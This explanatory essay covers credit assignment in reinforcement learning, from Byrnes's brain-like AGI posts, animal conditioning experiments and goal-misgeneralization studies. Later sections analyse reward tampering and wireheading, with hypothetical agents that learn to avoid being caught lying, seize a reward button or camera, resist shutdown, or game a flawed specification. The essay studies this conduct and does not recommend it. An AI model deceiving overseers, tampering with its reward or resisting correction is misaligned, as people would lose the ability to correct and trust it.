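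When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, one model's score on a set of competition problems fell from 75% to 20%, averaged over four layers tested separately. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons barely changed the score. In one of the four layers, zeroing the value neurons also lowered performance on other reasoning tasks but left factual recall almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons and the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity.

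They also looked for TD errors. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer many times from the end of each one. If the share of correct endings rose from 40% to 90% over a paragraph, that paragraph had an error of about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors, and they called its most important inputs "dopamine neurons". In two of their examples, one such neuron became more active when the model found a key step and less active when it made a mistake. But the overall relationship was weak. Even after they dropped paragraphs with errors smaller than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model.

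The signal was still useful. Three models solved an average of 72% of the competition problems when they wrote four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest, compared with 66% when they chose at random.

None of this shows that a language model learns by TD. The researchers used TD to train the value probe, while the language model stayed fixed. The signal could have arisen because a model that predicts text benefits from tracking whether an argument is going well. Many of the same neurons carried value information before any reinforcement learning. The sets of value neurons in a base model and in two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning had an overlap of about 0.28, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. Evidence that the model learns by TD would have to show that the error signal changes its later predictions in the way the TD rule requires. The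 optogenetic experiments on rats tested dopamine in this way.

An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), came closer to such a test. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into separate features, and found features that closely matched TD errors. Altering these features changed the model's estimates of how good each action was. This suggests that the model can carry out something like a TD computation while it reads a prompt, but its weights don't change as it does this, and it was originally trained only to predict the next token.

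These studies give Herd's proposal limited support. They suggest that people can read value-like information from a network with no separate critic, but in Xu and colleagues' study that information was an estimate of whether an answer would be correct, not a preference among outcomes.

### Checking a plan against the reward function

The example of a jelly bean that leads to losing an arm tomorrow shows why it matters whether an agent can apply its reward function to an imagined future. LeCun's agent could compute the intrinsic cost of the injury directly, whereas Byrnes's depends on learned predictions to make the thought of it unattractive. An agent with only a critic relies on what it has learned from earlier rewards. Direct access to the reward function makes up for gaps in that experience, but the agent can still misjudge a plan if its world-model predicts the wrong outcome.

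| Design | Source of reward | Learning rule for value | Can the agent query the reward function about imagined futures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Innate circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem | TD-like updates between overrides, supervised learning at overrides | Partly: innate circuitry responds to imagined events through learned predictions of bodily reactions |
| LeCun | Hard-wired intrinsic cost | Predict the intrinsic cost at a later time; versions with discounted sums are possible | Yes: the intrinsic cost scores predicted states directly |
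| Silver and Sutton | Measurements from the environment and user feedback, combined by a trainable network | Not fixed; TD learning is one of the proposed tools | Indirectly: the world-model predicts the reward |
| PVLV | Primary rewards such as food, through fixed connections | Rescorla-Wagner-type updates when reward is present or expected | No: the model doesn't plan |
| Herd | Innate rewards | Critic learns to predict discounted future reward | No: the critic scores imagined outcomes, and real rewards correct it later |

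## What happens when the agent misreads what caused a reward?

All these designs attach value to something in the agent's own representation of the world, so a reward can only change the value of things in that representation. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of Byrnes's series, points out that credit assignment by TD learning therefore relies on the agent having correctly modelled the cause of the reward. Byrnes imagines that a woman named Tessa punches him in the stomach. Afterwards he may feel nervous when he sees her. If he had mistaken Tessa for her identical twin, Jessa, he would feel nervous around Jessa instead.

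Byrnes's weighted-sum formula makes the assumption more exact, because each error changes a concept's weight in proportion to the concept's activity, $x$. The true cause of a reward can gain value only if the agent has a concept for it and that concept is active, or still has an eligibility trace, when the error occurs. Every other active concept changes by the same rule, even if it had nothing to do with the reward. In the twins example, $x$ is 1 for Jessa and 0 for Tessa, so with a learning rate of 0.5, an error of −1 lowers Jessa's weight to −0.5 and leaves Tessa's at 0. A learner that looks back from the reward, as in ANCCR, can discount cues that are always present, but it too can credit only cues it has represented.

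Finding out the truth later doesn't by itself remove his fear of Jessa. His belief about who threw the punch changes at once, but the weights change only through further prediction errors. For a textbook TD learner, a harmless meeting with Jessa produces an error of +0.5 and halves the fear. In Byrnes's circuit, a meeting with no override may produce no error at all, so the nervousness could last until some innate reaction corrected it. He could still avoid Tessa, because the thought of meeting her would now remind him of the punch.

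### A state that leaves something out

The same assumption appears in Sutton and Barto's eight-episode example, which uses a table of states. TD learning gave A a value of 0.75, while Monte Carlo learning gave it 0. TD's answer is better only if B completely describes the situation, and one episode from A is too little evidence to tell whether it does.

Now suppose the agent collects 800 episodes in the same proportions. All 100 that begin in A pass through B and end with no reward, and 600 of the 700 that begin in B end with a reward of 1. Starting in A clearly affects the outcome, yet TD(0) still gives both states a value of 0.75, because it averages all 800 visits to B and then copies the result to A. Monte Carlo learning correctly gives A a value of 0, although its value for B still averages two different situations. More data can't help the TD learner, because its state B doesn't record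 whether the agent came from A. If it splits B into "B after A" and "B otherwise", their values become 0 and about 0.86, and the value of A falls to 0.

The assumption can also speed up learning. In an exercise about the drive home, Sutton and Barto imagine that the driver moves to a new office building but still joins the highway at the same place. Her old estimates of the time left from the highway onwards remain good, so TD learning can use them at once to correct her estimates for the new car park and the first few streets. This works because the time left when she enters the highway doesn't depend on where she started. If her new job also finished an hour later, when the roads were emptier, her highway estimates would be too high, and TD would pass that error back to every earlier stage until she had relearned them or added the time of day to her states.

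### When a cause and a coincidence occur together

In Byrnes's account, a thought contains many concepts at once, and they compete for credit. For example, if he is pleasantly surprised to win a prize, his brain might credit his hard work and skill, or his lucky underwear.

Suppose hard work is the real cause, but he has worn the underwear every time. The weights for hard work and the underwear both start at 0, each prize is worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. At the first prize the error is 1, so each weight rises to 0.5. The weights now add up to 1, so the error is 0 at every later prize and neither weight changes again. He predicts those prizes correctly but still gives the underwear half the credit.

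The result is worse if the coincidence came first. If the underwear already had a weight of 1 from earlier successes, the first prize for hard work would produce no prediction error, so hard work would gain no weight. This is blocking, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule explained for tones and lights. Byrnes describes credit assignment as "finders keepers" because the first concept to predict a reward well keeps the credit unless a later one predicts it better.

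That can happen only if the cause and the coincidence don't always occur together. Suppose he alternates between two kinds of contest. In the first, he wears the underwear but hasn't worked hard, and he wins nothing. In the second, he wears the underwear and has worked hard, and he wins. Over each pair of contests, the underwear's weight falls by a quarter, and hard work gains the weight that the underwear loses.

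| Pairs of contests | Shared credit at first: work / underwear | Underwear learned first: work / underwear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 1 |
| 1 | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.06 |

Whether the agent can tell two possible causes apart depends partly on its own choices. If a man always works hard and always wears his lucky underwear, he can't learn which one leads to success. Undeserved dislikes are particularly likely to last, because the agent avoids what it dislikes. A person who overrates a restaurant goes back and is disappointed, but a person who blames oysters for an illness that the wine caused stops eating oysters and never learns that they were harmless.

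Separating trials also move credit to whatever controls the reward, which may not be what the designer intended. Byrnes points out that "negative reward for lying" can be hard to tell apart from "negative reward for getting caught lying". Suppose a designer gives an AI a reward of −1 whenever someone catches it lying. After the first punishment, "lying" and "getting caught" each have a weight of −0.5. The first lie that nobody notices brings a reward of 0, so the error is +0.5 and the weight on lying rises to −0.25. With enough lies of both kinds, the weight on lying approaches 0 and the weight on getting caught approaches −1. The agent has then correctly identified what causes its punishments, and has learned to avoid getting caught.

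### Good predictions and bad plans

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because falling air pressure causes both. Someone who dreads a low needle will predict the weather well, but they can't prevent the storm by pushing the needle back up.

Suppose a storm has a reward of −1 and follows 90% of low barometer readings and 10% of high ones. TD learning will give these readings values of −0.9 and −0.1. An agent that chose actions by these values alone would expect to gain 0.8 by pushing the needle from low to high, but the chance of a storm would still be 90%. The values are correct only for the policy under which the agent learned them, which was to leave the barometer alone. The agent would soon learn from experience that pushing the needle doesn't help, provided it distinguished a needle it had pushed from one that rose by itself.

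In Byrnes's design, the agent might prefer the needle up even when it knows that this won't prevent the storm. A good world-model should make the experiment unnecessary, because it would predict the storm whatever the agent did to the needle. But suppose that low needles and storms have always occurred together, so that each has a weight of −0.5. The thought of a storm with a low needle then has a value of −1, while the thought of the same storm with the needle pushed up has a value of −0.5. The agent prefers the second because part of its dislike of storms has become attached to the low needle. This follows from the weighted-sum formula, which Byrnes offers only as an approximation. It suggests that the agent can still have a misplaced desire after an accurate world-model has corrected its prediction.

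Animals may distinguish between events they observe and events they cause. In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone, and separately that the same light came before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if they inferred that the light must have occurred. They looked for food less often when they caused the tone themselves by pressing a new lever, as we would expect if they understood that the lever press, not the light, had caused the tone. Other researchers later argued that pressing the lever simply interfered with looking for food, so it isn't certain that the rats reasoned about causes.

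### Byrnes's rule for assigning credit

Byrnes's first approximation to the brain's rule is "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." When he first ate *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish layer cake, the thought of eating it was active while he tasted something sweet, so that thought came to predict sweetness and acquired positive valence. He stresses that a simple, fixed algorithm assigns the credit and the person has no choice in it, which is why someone can feel fond of lucky underwear while knowing that it does nothing.

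The rule is very sensitive to timing. Suppose Byrnes is walking down the street, thinking about a television show he watched last night, when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain updated at once, it would blame the show, and he would expect back pain whenever he thought of it. The brain must therefore attend to the punch before it assigns credit. Byrnes thinks it mostly does, though it may still blame the show a little. In June 2026 he added a pause in learning for moments when attention jumps, which would help keep the brain from blaming the earlier thought.

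The brain's wiring also limits what can get credit. For example, if the predictor for nausea received no input about sounds, it couldn't learn to associate a sound with nausea. Byrnes gives two reasons why evolution might have favoured such limits. A predictor with fewer candidates learns faster if the right one is among them. And making one predictor more accurate may not improve the larger system it belongs to.

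A person can't directly decide where credit goes, but has some indirect influence. Byrnes once tried not to cry when his boss yelled at him, and cried anyway, because the relevant Thought Assessor had rated tears as appropriate. Someone who hates a task and wants to like it can make some progress by thinking the right thoughts at the right moments. Byrnes treats motivated reasoning as another example of this influence. The Thought Generator searches for thoughts with high valence, so it also tends to find thoughts whose valence is high because they distort the score. A brain-like AGI might influence credit more easily than a person can, since it might be able to edit its Thought Assessors directly.

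*My AGI Threat Model*, an older post by Byrnes, describes credit assignment as an implicit inference about what caused the prediction error. The inference relies on the agent's current understanding of the world, so it will sometimes be wrong. Designers can't count on the agent to guard against these mistakes, because credit assignment is how it comes to want anything. The problem is worst at the start of training, when the world-model has no concepts to credit.

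The post illustrates the danger with a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she was in love, and turned out to have the flu. In January 2026 Byrnes decided that he had misclassified the story in a similar passage elsewhere in his work. He now thinks that her brain assigned credit correctly, and that an innate reaction was triggered for an odd reason. This matters to a designer because making the agent better at finding causes would help with the twins, but not if the reward function itself responded to the wrong thing.

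Even correctly assigned credit can go wrong later, if the concept it was assigned to changes. Byrnes imagines an AGI that values doing what its human supervisor wants. At first it thinks the supervisor has one consistent set of wishes, but as it learns more psychology, it realises that those wishes conflict and depend on the situation. The concept it valued no longer matches anything in its world-model, and it isn't obvious what the value will attach to instead.

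### How animals and people assign credit

Experiments on conditioned taste aversion showed that animals don't treat all possible causes equally. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click with every lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite. Both groups had met the same cues, so a learning rule that credited every active cue would have made both groups avoid all of them to some degree. The bias is usually helpful, but it would make a rat slow to learn that a noise was making it ill.

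Coincidence can shape the behaviour of an agent that lacks a suitable bias. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed repetitive habits, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner of the cage. Skinner compared these habits to superstitions because he thought each bird had repeated whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and found that their birds eventually spent most of the time just before food was due pecking. They concluded that much of the behaviour was a natural reaction to expecting food. Skinner's experiment is therefore weaker evidence of misplaced credit than he thought.

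Brain damage gives a clearer case. In *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010) had monkeys choose among three options whose chances of reward kept changing, before and after surgical damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The damaged monkeys had trouble finding the best option after the options had changed places. They switched between options more than before, so inflexibility doesn't explain the trouble, and they still responded to changes in reward. But they had lost the link between a particular reward and the choice that had earned it. Their behaviour instead reflected a running average of what they had recently chosen and how much reward they had recently received.

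Suppose a monkey chooses A four times without reward, then tries B and gets juice. An intact monkey credits B. If the credit instead spreads over recent choices, with each choice getting 80% as much as the one after it, B gets 1 and the four choices of A get 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Those four add up to about 2.4, so the juice strengthens A more than twice as much as B.

*Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* describes this pattern as a "spread of effect". Credit can spread forwards to later choices as well as backwards to earlier ones. A person might choose A again even after it led to a large loss, if A had gone well on earlier trials. The paper found no evidence of the same fault in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is nearer the middle of the brain, when they learned from their own choices.

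The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* identifies area 47/12o, on the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex, as the critical region in monkeys for linking a reward to the choice that caused it. When researchers damage this area or temporarily disrupt it with ultrasound, monkeys tend to repeat choices they made while rewards were generally plentiful, even choices that didn't produce any of those rewards. Activity in some other regions follows this general level of reward regardless of what the animal chose. The review suggests that animals with no prefrontal cortex may learn mainly from this cruder signal.

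Intact animals also respond to the general level of reward, but in different ways. *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* reports that human volunteers were more likely to switch when rewards had been plentiful, whereas monkeys in earlier work had been more likely to stay. In its reanalysis of older data from 190 sessions with intact monkeys and 45 with monkeys that had damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, the damage changed how both specific rewards and the general level of reward affected the monkeys' choices. Switching when rewards are plentiful might make sense for someone who expects the alternatives to be good too, so responding to the general level of reward isn't always a mistake in assigning credit.

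Brain scans of healthy monkeys fit the lesion results. Chau, Sallet and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning*, found that activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether monkeys would stay with a choice after a win and leave it after a loss. The strength of the link between this region's activity and the amygdala's depended on whether the reward was relevant to the choice. In a second task, the amygdala also carried signals about irrelevant rewards. The lesион results show that something in the region is necessary for assigning credit, but scans can't show that these signals assign it.

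The lesions suggest that Byrnes's rule, which credits "whatever thought is active," depends on the brain keeping the right thought active. The paper on the human patients notes that the lateral orbitofrontal cortex may maintain a representation of the current choice until its outcome arrives. If that representation is lost or mixes with others, even an accurate reward signal broadcast across the brain will strengthen the wrong choices.

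Animals may also have to work out which situation they are in before they can learn anything about it. In a latent-cause model, an animal uses Bayes' rule to decide whether a new trial belongs with its old experiences. Suppose a rat has had a shock after 95% of tones, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the rules have changed so that shocks no longer come. After one tone without a shock, the probability that the rules have changed is

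$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.51$$

After a second, it is about 0.95. From then on, the rat would attribute the safe tones to a new situation, and its memory of the dangerous one would barely change. This could explain why fear often returns after extinction.

Samuel Gershman, Yael Niv and colleagues tested the idea in 2013. If shocks gradually become less frequent, no single trial is surprising enough to suggest a new situation, so the rat should revise its old memory instead. During extinction, they gave some rats a few shocks at growing intervals and others the same number at shrinking intervals. Fear returned less in the first group. An ordinary error-correcting rule could produce some difference between the groups, because the order of the shocks affects the final strength of the association. But it doesn't obviously explain why fear that had apparently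 gone should return later, since the rule erases the old association as it learns.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

AI researchers have deliberately produced the same kind of mistake, which they call *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Byrnes treats this as roughly the same problem as inner misalignment, a mismatch between the learned value function and the reward.

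The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the player jumps over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Its reward had always come from the coin, but during training, reaching the right-hand end had predicted reward just as well.

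This is close to the example of hard work and lucky underwear, and the remedy is similar. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels sharply reduced the failures. But the two-feature rule would split the credit evenly between position and the coin, whereas the agent relied much more on position. A neural network learns some features sooner and more easily than others. Moving right leads to reward before an agent has learned to recognise a coin, so "finders keepers" may partly explain this, though the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

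Other experiments by Langosco's group show how hard it can be to predict which feature an agent will pursue. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem, so colour had mattered more than shape. In another maze, cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

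Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network trained on a version of the cheese maze. The network pursued different goals in different contexts, and eleven of its internal channels tracked where the cheese was. By changing their activity, the researchers could partly steer the agent towards other places. So the network had represented the true source of reward, even though it didn't always act on it. This fits the idea that a cause and a coincidence can both get credit for a reward, and that which one controls behaviour depends on the layout of the maze.

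Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, also in 2022, described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected one penalty after another. Its weights no longer changed after training, so the penalties could have affected its behaviour only if it had learned during training to treat them as a reason to stop following.

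Changing how designers choose the training levels may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on random levels with methods that select levels where the agent does much worse than it could. If levels that separate the true goal from the coincidence are rare, an agent can fail them and still earn a high average reward. The second kind of method will choose those levels more often. In simple grid worlds, these methods were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always find the right policy. They also need a generator that can produce the separating levels, so the designers must already have some idea of what might vary.

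### When experience corrects the mistake

Most of these agents stopped learning before the test. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning throughout its life, so disappointing rewards should usually correct a value function that has generalised badly. In CoinRun, an agent that kept learning would get no reward when it ran past the coin, which would give it a reason to change its behaviour.

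Another experiment by Shah's group supports this reply but also shows its limits. An agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it chopped every tree it could, which did no harm because it was clumsy. As it became more skilful, it kept doing this and destroyed the forest. After a long time with few trees and little reward, it learned to harvest them sustainably. Experience corrected the mistake only after the damage was done, and the correction would have been useless if the trees had been unable to grow back.

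Byrnes's exception for irreversible actions would also cover an AGI that copied itself or edited its own reward function. The diner who has given up oysters resembles his other exception, deliberate avoidance. Apart from these exceptions, he argues that a reader who stressed misgeneralization was relying too much on systems that train once and then stop learning.

The reader replied that some mistakes would never be corrected, because the reward function doesn't cover them. For example, one person might conclude that all minds matter, including minds that run on computers, and another that only flesh-and-blood humans do. Both conclusions might fit their innate rewards equally well. Byrnes disputed the example because he thinks human social instincts respond to beliefs, so merely believing that a program was suffering could trigger an innate reaction. But he agreed that nobody can hope to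 write a reward function that reliably evaluates an AI's behaviour all the way to superintelligence.

The reader also expected a sufficiently coherent AI to stop its values from changing further. Byrnes accepts that this is an important case, and people already do something similar on a small scale. Someone who leaves their phone across the room to get work done is using one desire to control the future rewards of another. An AGI that understood its own learning could go further and choose what gets credit for a reward.

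Whether this would be good or bad depends on what the agent thinks of its own desires. Suppose designers want an AGI to obey the law. It might value obeying the law but dislike having that value, much as a person may resent a craving. It would then have a reason to weaken the value, either by changing its code or by directing its thoughts so that something else got the credit. Byrnes thinks that, by default, the agent is more likely to want to keep the value, because it can see that doing so will lead it to obey the law. The same reasoning would lead an agent with a mistaken goal to protect that goal.

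When such a mistake leaves a trained agent wanting the wrong thing, designers can for now switch it off and change the reward or the training levels. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent is competent enough to foresee the intervention and plan around it. From then on, the agent would need to be *corrigible*, meaning that it wants people to remain able to correct it. He sees no realistic way to make it impossible for a highly intelligent agent to interfere with its own training, so the agent would need the right motivation before it was clever enough to resist having it installed.

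## Would such an agent come to want the reward itself?

Lying doesn't always lead to getting caught, so an agent can learn which of the two brings the punishment. During training, however, the outcome a designer wants and the signal that rewards it almost always occur together. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot presses a button that sends a reward of 1 each time she sees a tidy room. After a thousand tidy rooms, the robot has also received a thousand reward signals, and it could have come to value either the tidy rooms or the signals.

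*Wireheading* means obtaining the reward signal itself instead of the things the designers meant it to track. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. Some rats pressed it for 24 hours, without stopping to eat or rest, until they collapsed.

More training of the same kind can't tell the robot which of the two its owner cares about. Let $D$ be everything it has experienced so far. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two hypotheses are

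$$\frac{P(\text{signal matters} \mid D)}{P(\text{room matters} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{signal matters})}{P(\text{room matters})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{signal matters})}{P(D \mid \text{room matters})}$$

Both hypotheses predict the same experiences, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. What the robot comes to value must then depend on its initial biases, the order in which it learns things, or its own experiments.

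### The argument that a capable agent will tamper

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program will try to win. A sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors so that they always report 1. In their model, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected reward, whereas a *utility agent* scores the predicted state of the world with a fixed function $u$:

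$$V^{\text{RL}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_u(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $B$ stands for the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the program expects to win 70% of its games and lose the rest, so honest play is worth 0.4 under either formula. If it tampers with its sensor and neglects the game, it will lose but still receive a reward of 1. The reinforcement learning agent tampers because it values tampering at 1, while the utility agent values tampering at −1 and keeps playing.

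*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised reinforcement learning agents, includes one that gets more reward by taking over its reward signal than by following the rules of its task. The agent takes over the signal because it picks whatever plan it expects to bring the most reward. The demonstration can't show whether training would produce an agent that plans this way.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would end up tampering with its reward even if it began unsure what the reward depended on. In their example, a box displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on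 the number the camera reads. Cohen and colleagues call this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal".

The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a day, the agent has 1,000 days left, and it thinks the hypotheses equally likely. If the reward depends on the box, the agent loses at most one day's reward by running the test. If the reward depends on what the camera sees, the agent can gain an extra 0.2 a day, or 200 in all. The expected benefit is therefore at least 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 99.6. Because the camera does supply the reward, the test will show that holding up the paper works.

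The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the goal of controlling the signal.
4. Testing which goal is right costs little, whichever it turns out to be.
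5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win.

An agent with only a few permitted actions would not satisfy the fifth assumption, though Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that internet access could give it many more. Under the last two assumptions, the agent would be dangerous as well as disappointing. After putting its piece of paper in place, it could still make its reward slightly more secure by guarding the camera against accidents and people who might remove the paper. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. Writing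 for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors concluded that humanity would probably not survive if one were deployed.

The second assumption depends on another, unstated one. An agent has a reason to find out what controls its reward only if it is already trying to get more reward, or at least treats reward as evidence of what it should be trying to do. Critics of the argument deny that training by reward produces such an agent.

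### Plans judged by learned values

Alexander Turner, who worked on the cheese maze study, made this objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He argued that reward is a tool for changing an agent and need not be something the agent wants. When an agent is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to put the rubbish there. If the agent has never tampered with its reward, training has never strengthened a tendency to tamper. Turner accepted that an agent could come to value its reward, but he didn't think training would produce this by default.

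In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent that starts with no desires. A simple process, which he calls a little demon, compares the reward with how strongly the agent desires what is happening, and adjusts the desire to bring the two closer. If the agent's desire for a situation is 10 points but the situation brings a reward of −5, the process lowers the desire, perhaps to 2.5, by changing the value of whatever the agent is thinking about. It does this without any understanding of the world, the reward function or what the desires mean.

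The agent and the editing process together tend towards higher reward, but the agent itself wants only what the process has made it want so far. It may know that a plan would bring a large reward and still feel no attraction to the plan.

Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is sure that it would produce intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent. Suppose his world-model predicts that cocaine would bring a reward of 10, but the thought of taking it has a valence guess of 0, while the thought of a walk has a valence guess of 1. He goes for the walk because its valence guess is higher. If he took cocaine once and received a reward of 10, a learning rate of 0.5 would raise its valence guess to 5, and next time he would choose it over the walk. This would explain why people become addicted to cocaine by using it and not by reading about it.

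The *observation-utility agent*, a design Daniel Dewey named in 2011, resists tampering for a similar reason. Abram Demski later explained it with a box that contains the code for scoring outcomes. An agent that tries to maximise the number coming out of the box has a reason to change the code. An observation-utility agent scores each predicted future with the code that is in the box now, so a future in which the room is dirty and the box has been rigged gets a low score. Byrnes considers a brain-like AGI closer to this design than to a reward maximiser, except that its rewards keep changing the code in the box.

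The two sides therefore disagree about whether the part of the agent that evaluates plans uses everything the agent knows about its reward. Cohen's agent uses its full intelligence to predict reward and then acts on the prediction. In Byrnes's design, a much simpler predictor evaluates plans, and it learns mainly from first-hand experience. A designer could build either kind. The commenter who expected capable agents to rely on explicit estimates in their world-models gave a reason to think that Byrnes's kind might turn into Cohen's. If plans that the world-model rated highly on "expected reward" kept turning out well, the value function could learn to rely on that rating.

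### Why the drive is possible but not inevitable

Byrnes distinguishes a *weak* wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a *strong* one, where it cares about nothing else. He compares a wireheading drive in people, very roughly, to the desire to feel good. Almost everyone has the weak form, and hardly anyone has the strong form. The weak form may be why some people try a drug after hearing that it feels wonderful.

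An agent can't want reward until its world-model contains a concept of reward and that concept has received credit. If credit goes to whatever the agent is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives, the concept will sometimes get credit, because the agent will sometimes be thinking about its reward at that moment. But food, friendship and everything else on its mind at such moments will get credit too.

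The order of events makes the drive less likely. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before a prediction error, the reward signal is a poor candidate because it arrives at the same moment as the error. The "finders keepers" effect also makes the drive less likely. Suppose a child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. The thought of candy already predicts it accurately, so there is no error and the idea of the signals gains no value. Byrnes adds that the brain may tend to credit simple sensory features over abstract ideas, though he says he is still confused about how this works.

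This protection lasts only as long as the older concept predicts reward well. If some candy is stale and gives no reward, the thought of candy predicts reward less reliably than the thought of the signals, and credit gradually moves to the signals, as it moved from the lucky underwear to hard work. This assumes that the agent thinks of the signals before each reward and has no other concept, such as "fresh candy", that predicts reward just as well. An agent with a rich world-model will usually have such a concept. But the reward signal is the only predictor that can never fail, so it can gain value whenever another concept mispredicts reward.

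Byrnes's post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* led to a long exchange about how close an agent's desires would be to the reward signal itself. He imagined an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button to be pressed and take control of it if it can. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring. If it did short the wire once, it would get the reward and want to do so again. Until then, it would judge the plan by its current values, so it would object both to bypassing the button and to becoming an agent that no longer cared about it.

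A commenter thought this stopping point was too delicate, because a very simple agent might enjoy watching videos of the button, a slightly smarter one would care about the real button, and an even smarter one would notice the wire. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would get no reward from the video and would lose interest. He agreed that wireheading is an attractor, meaning a state that is hard to leave, but denied that understanding the wire is enough to make an agent enter it. The commenter answered that people care about reality because evolution did much of the learning for them, so learning within one agent's lifetime might not be enough.

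The people in the building face much the same danger whether the agent wants the button pressed or the wire shorted. An agent that only wants the button pressed still has a reason to lock the door and stop anyone from disconnecting the button. Byrnes points out that an agent that wants to short the wire could foresee people shutting it down and repairing the fault, so it might first seize the power supply or build another AI as a guard. Comparing this agent to a person on a drug high is misleading because the danger comes before it shorts the wire.

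### Too little updating and too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an August 2025 post, Byrnes asks how long rewards should go on changing an agent's desires. He distinguishes this kind of learning from learning facts. Being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your beliefs but not your desires. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you want to do it again. TD learning, or something like it, produces this change in desires, and over time it brings the agent's desires closer to the reward function.

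A close match is dangerous if the reward function contains mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, an agent that fits the function perfectly will want that feedback even if it gets it by kidnapping people's families. This is *specification gaming*, in which the agent scores highly in a way that its designers didn't intend. Byrnes treats wireheading as a special case of it. A designer could prevent a close match by stopping the updates, but the agent would then keep whatever mistaken desires it had at that point. It might still want to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

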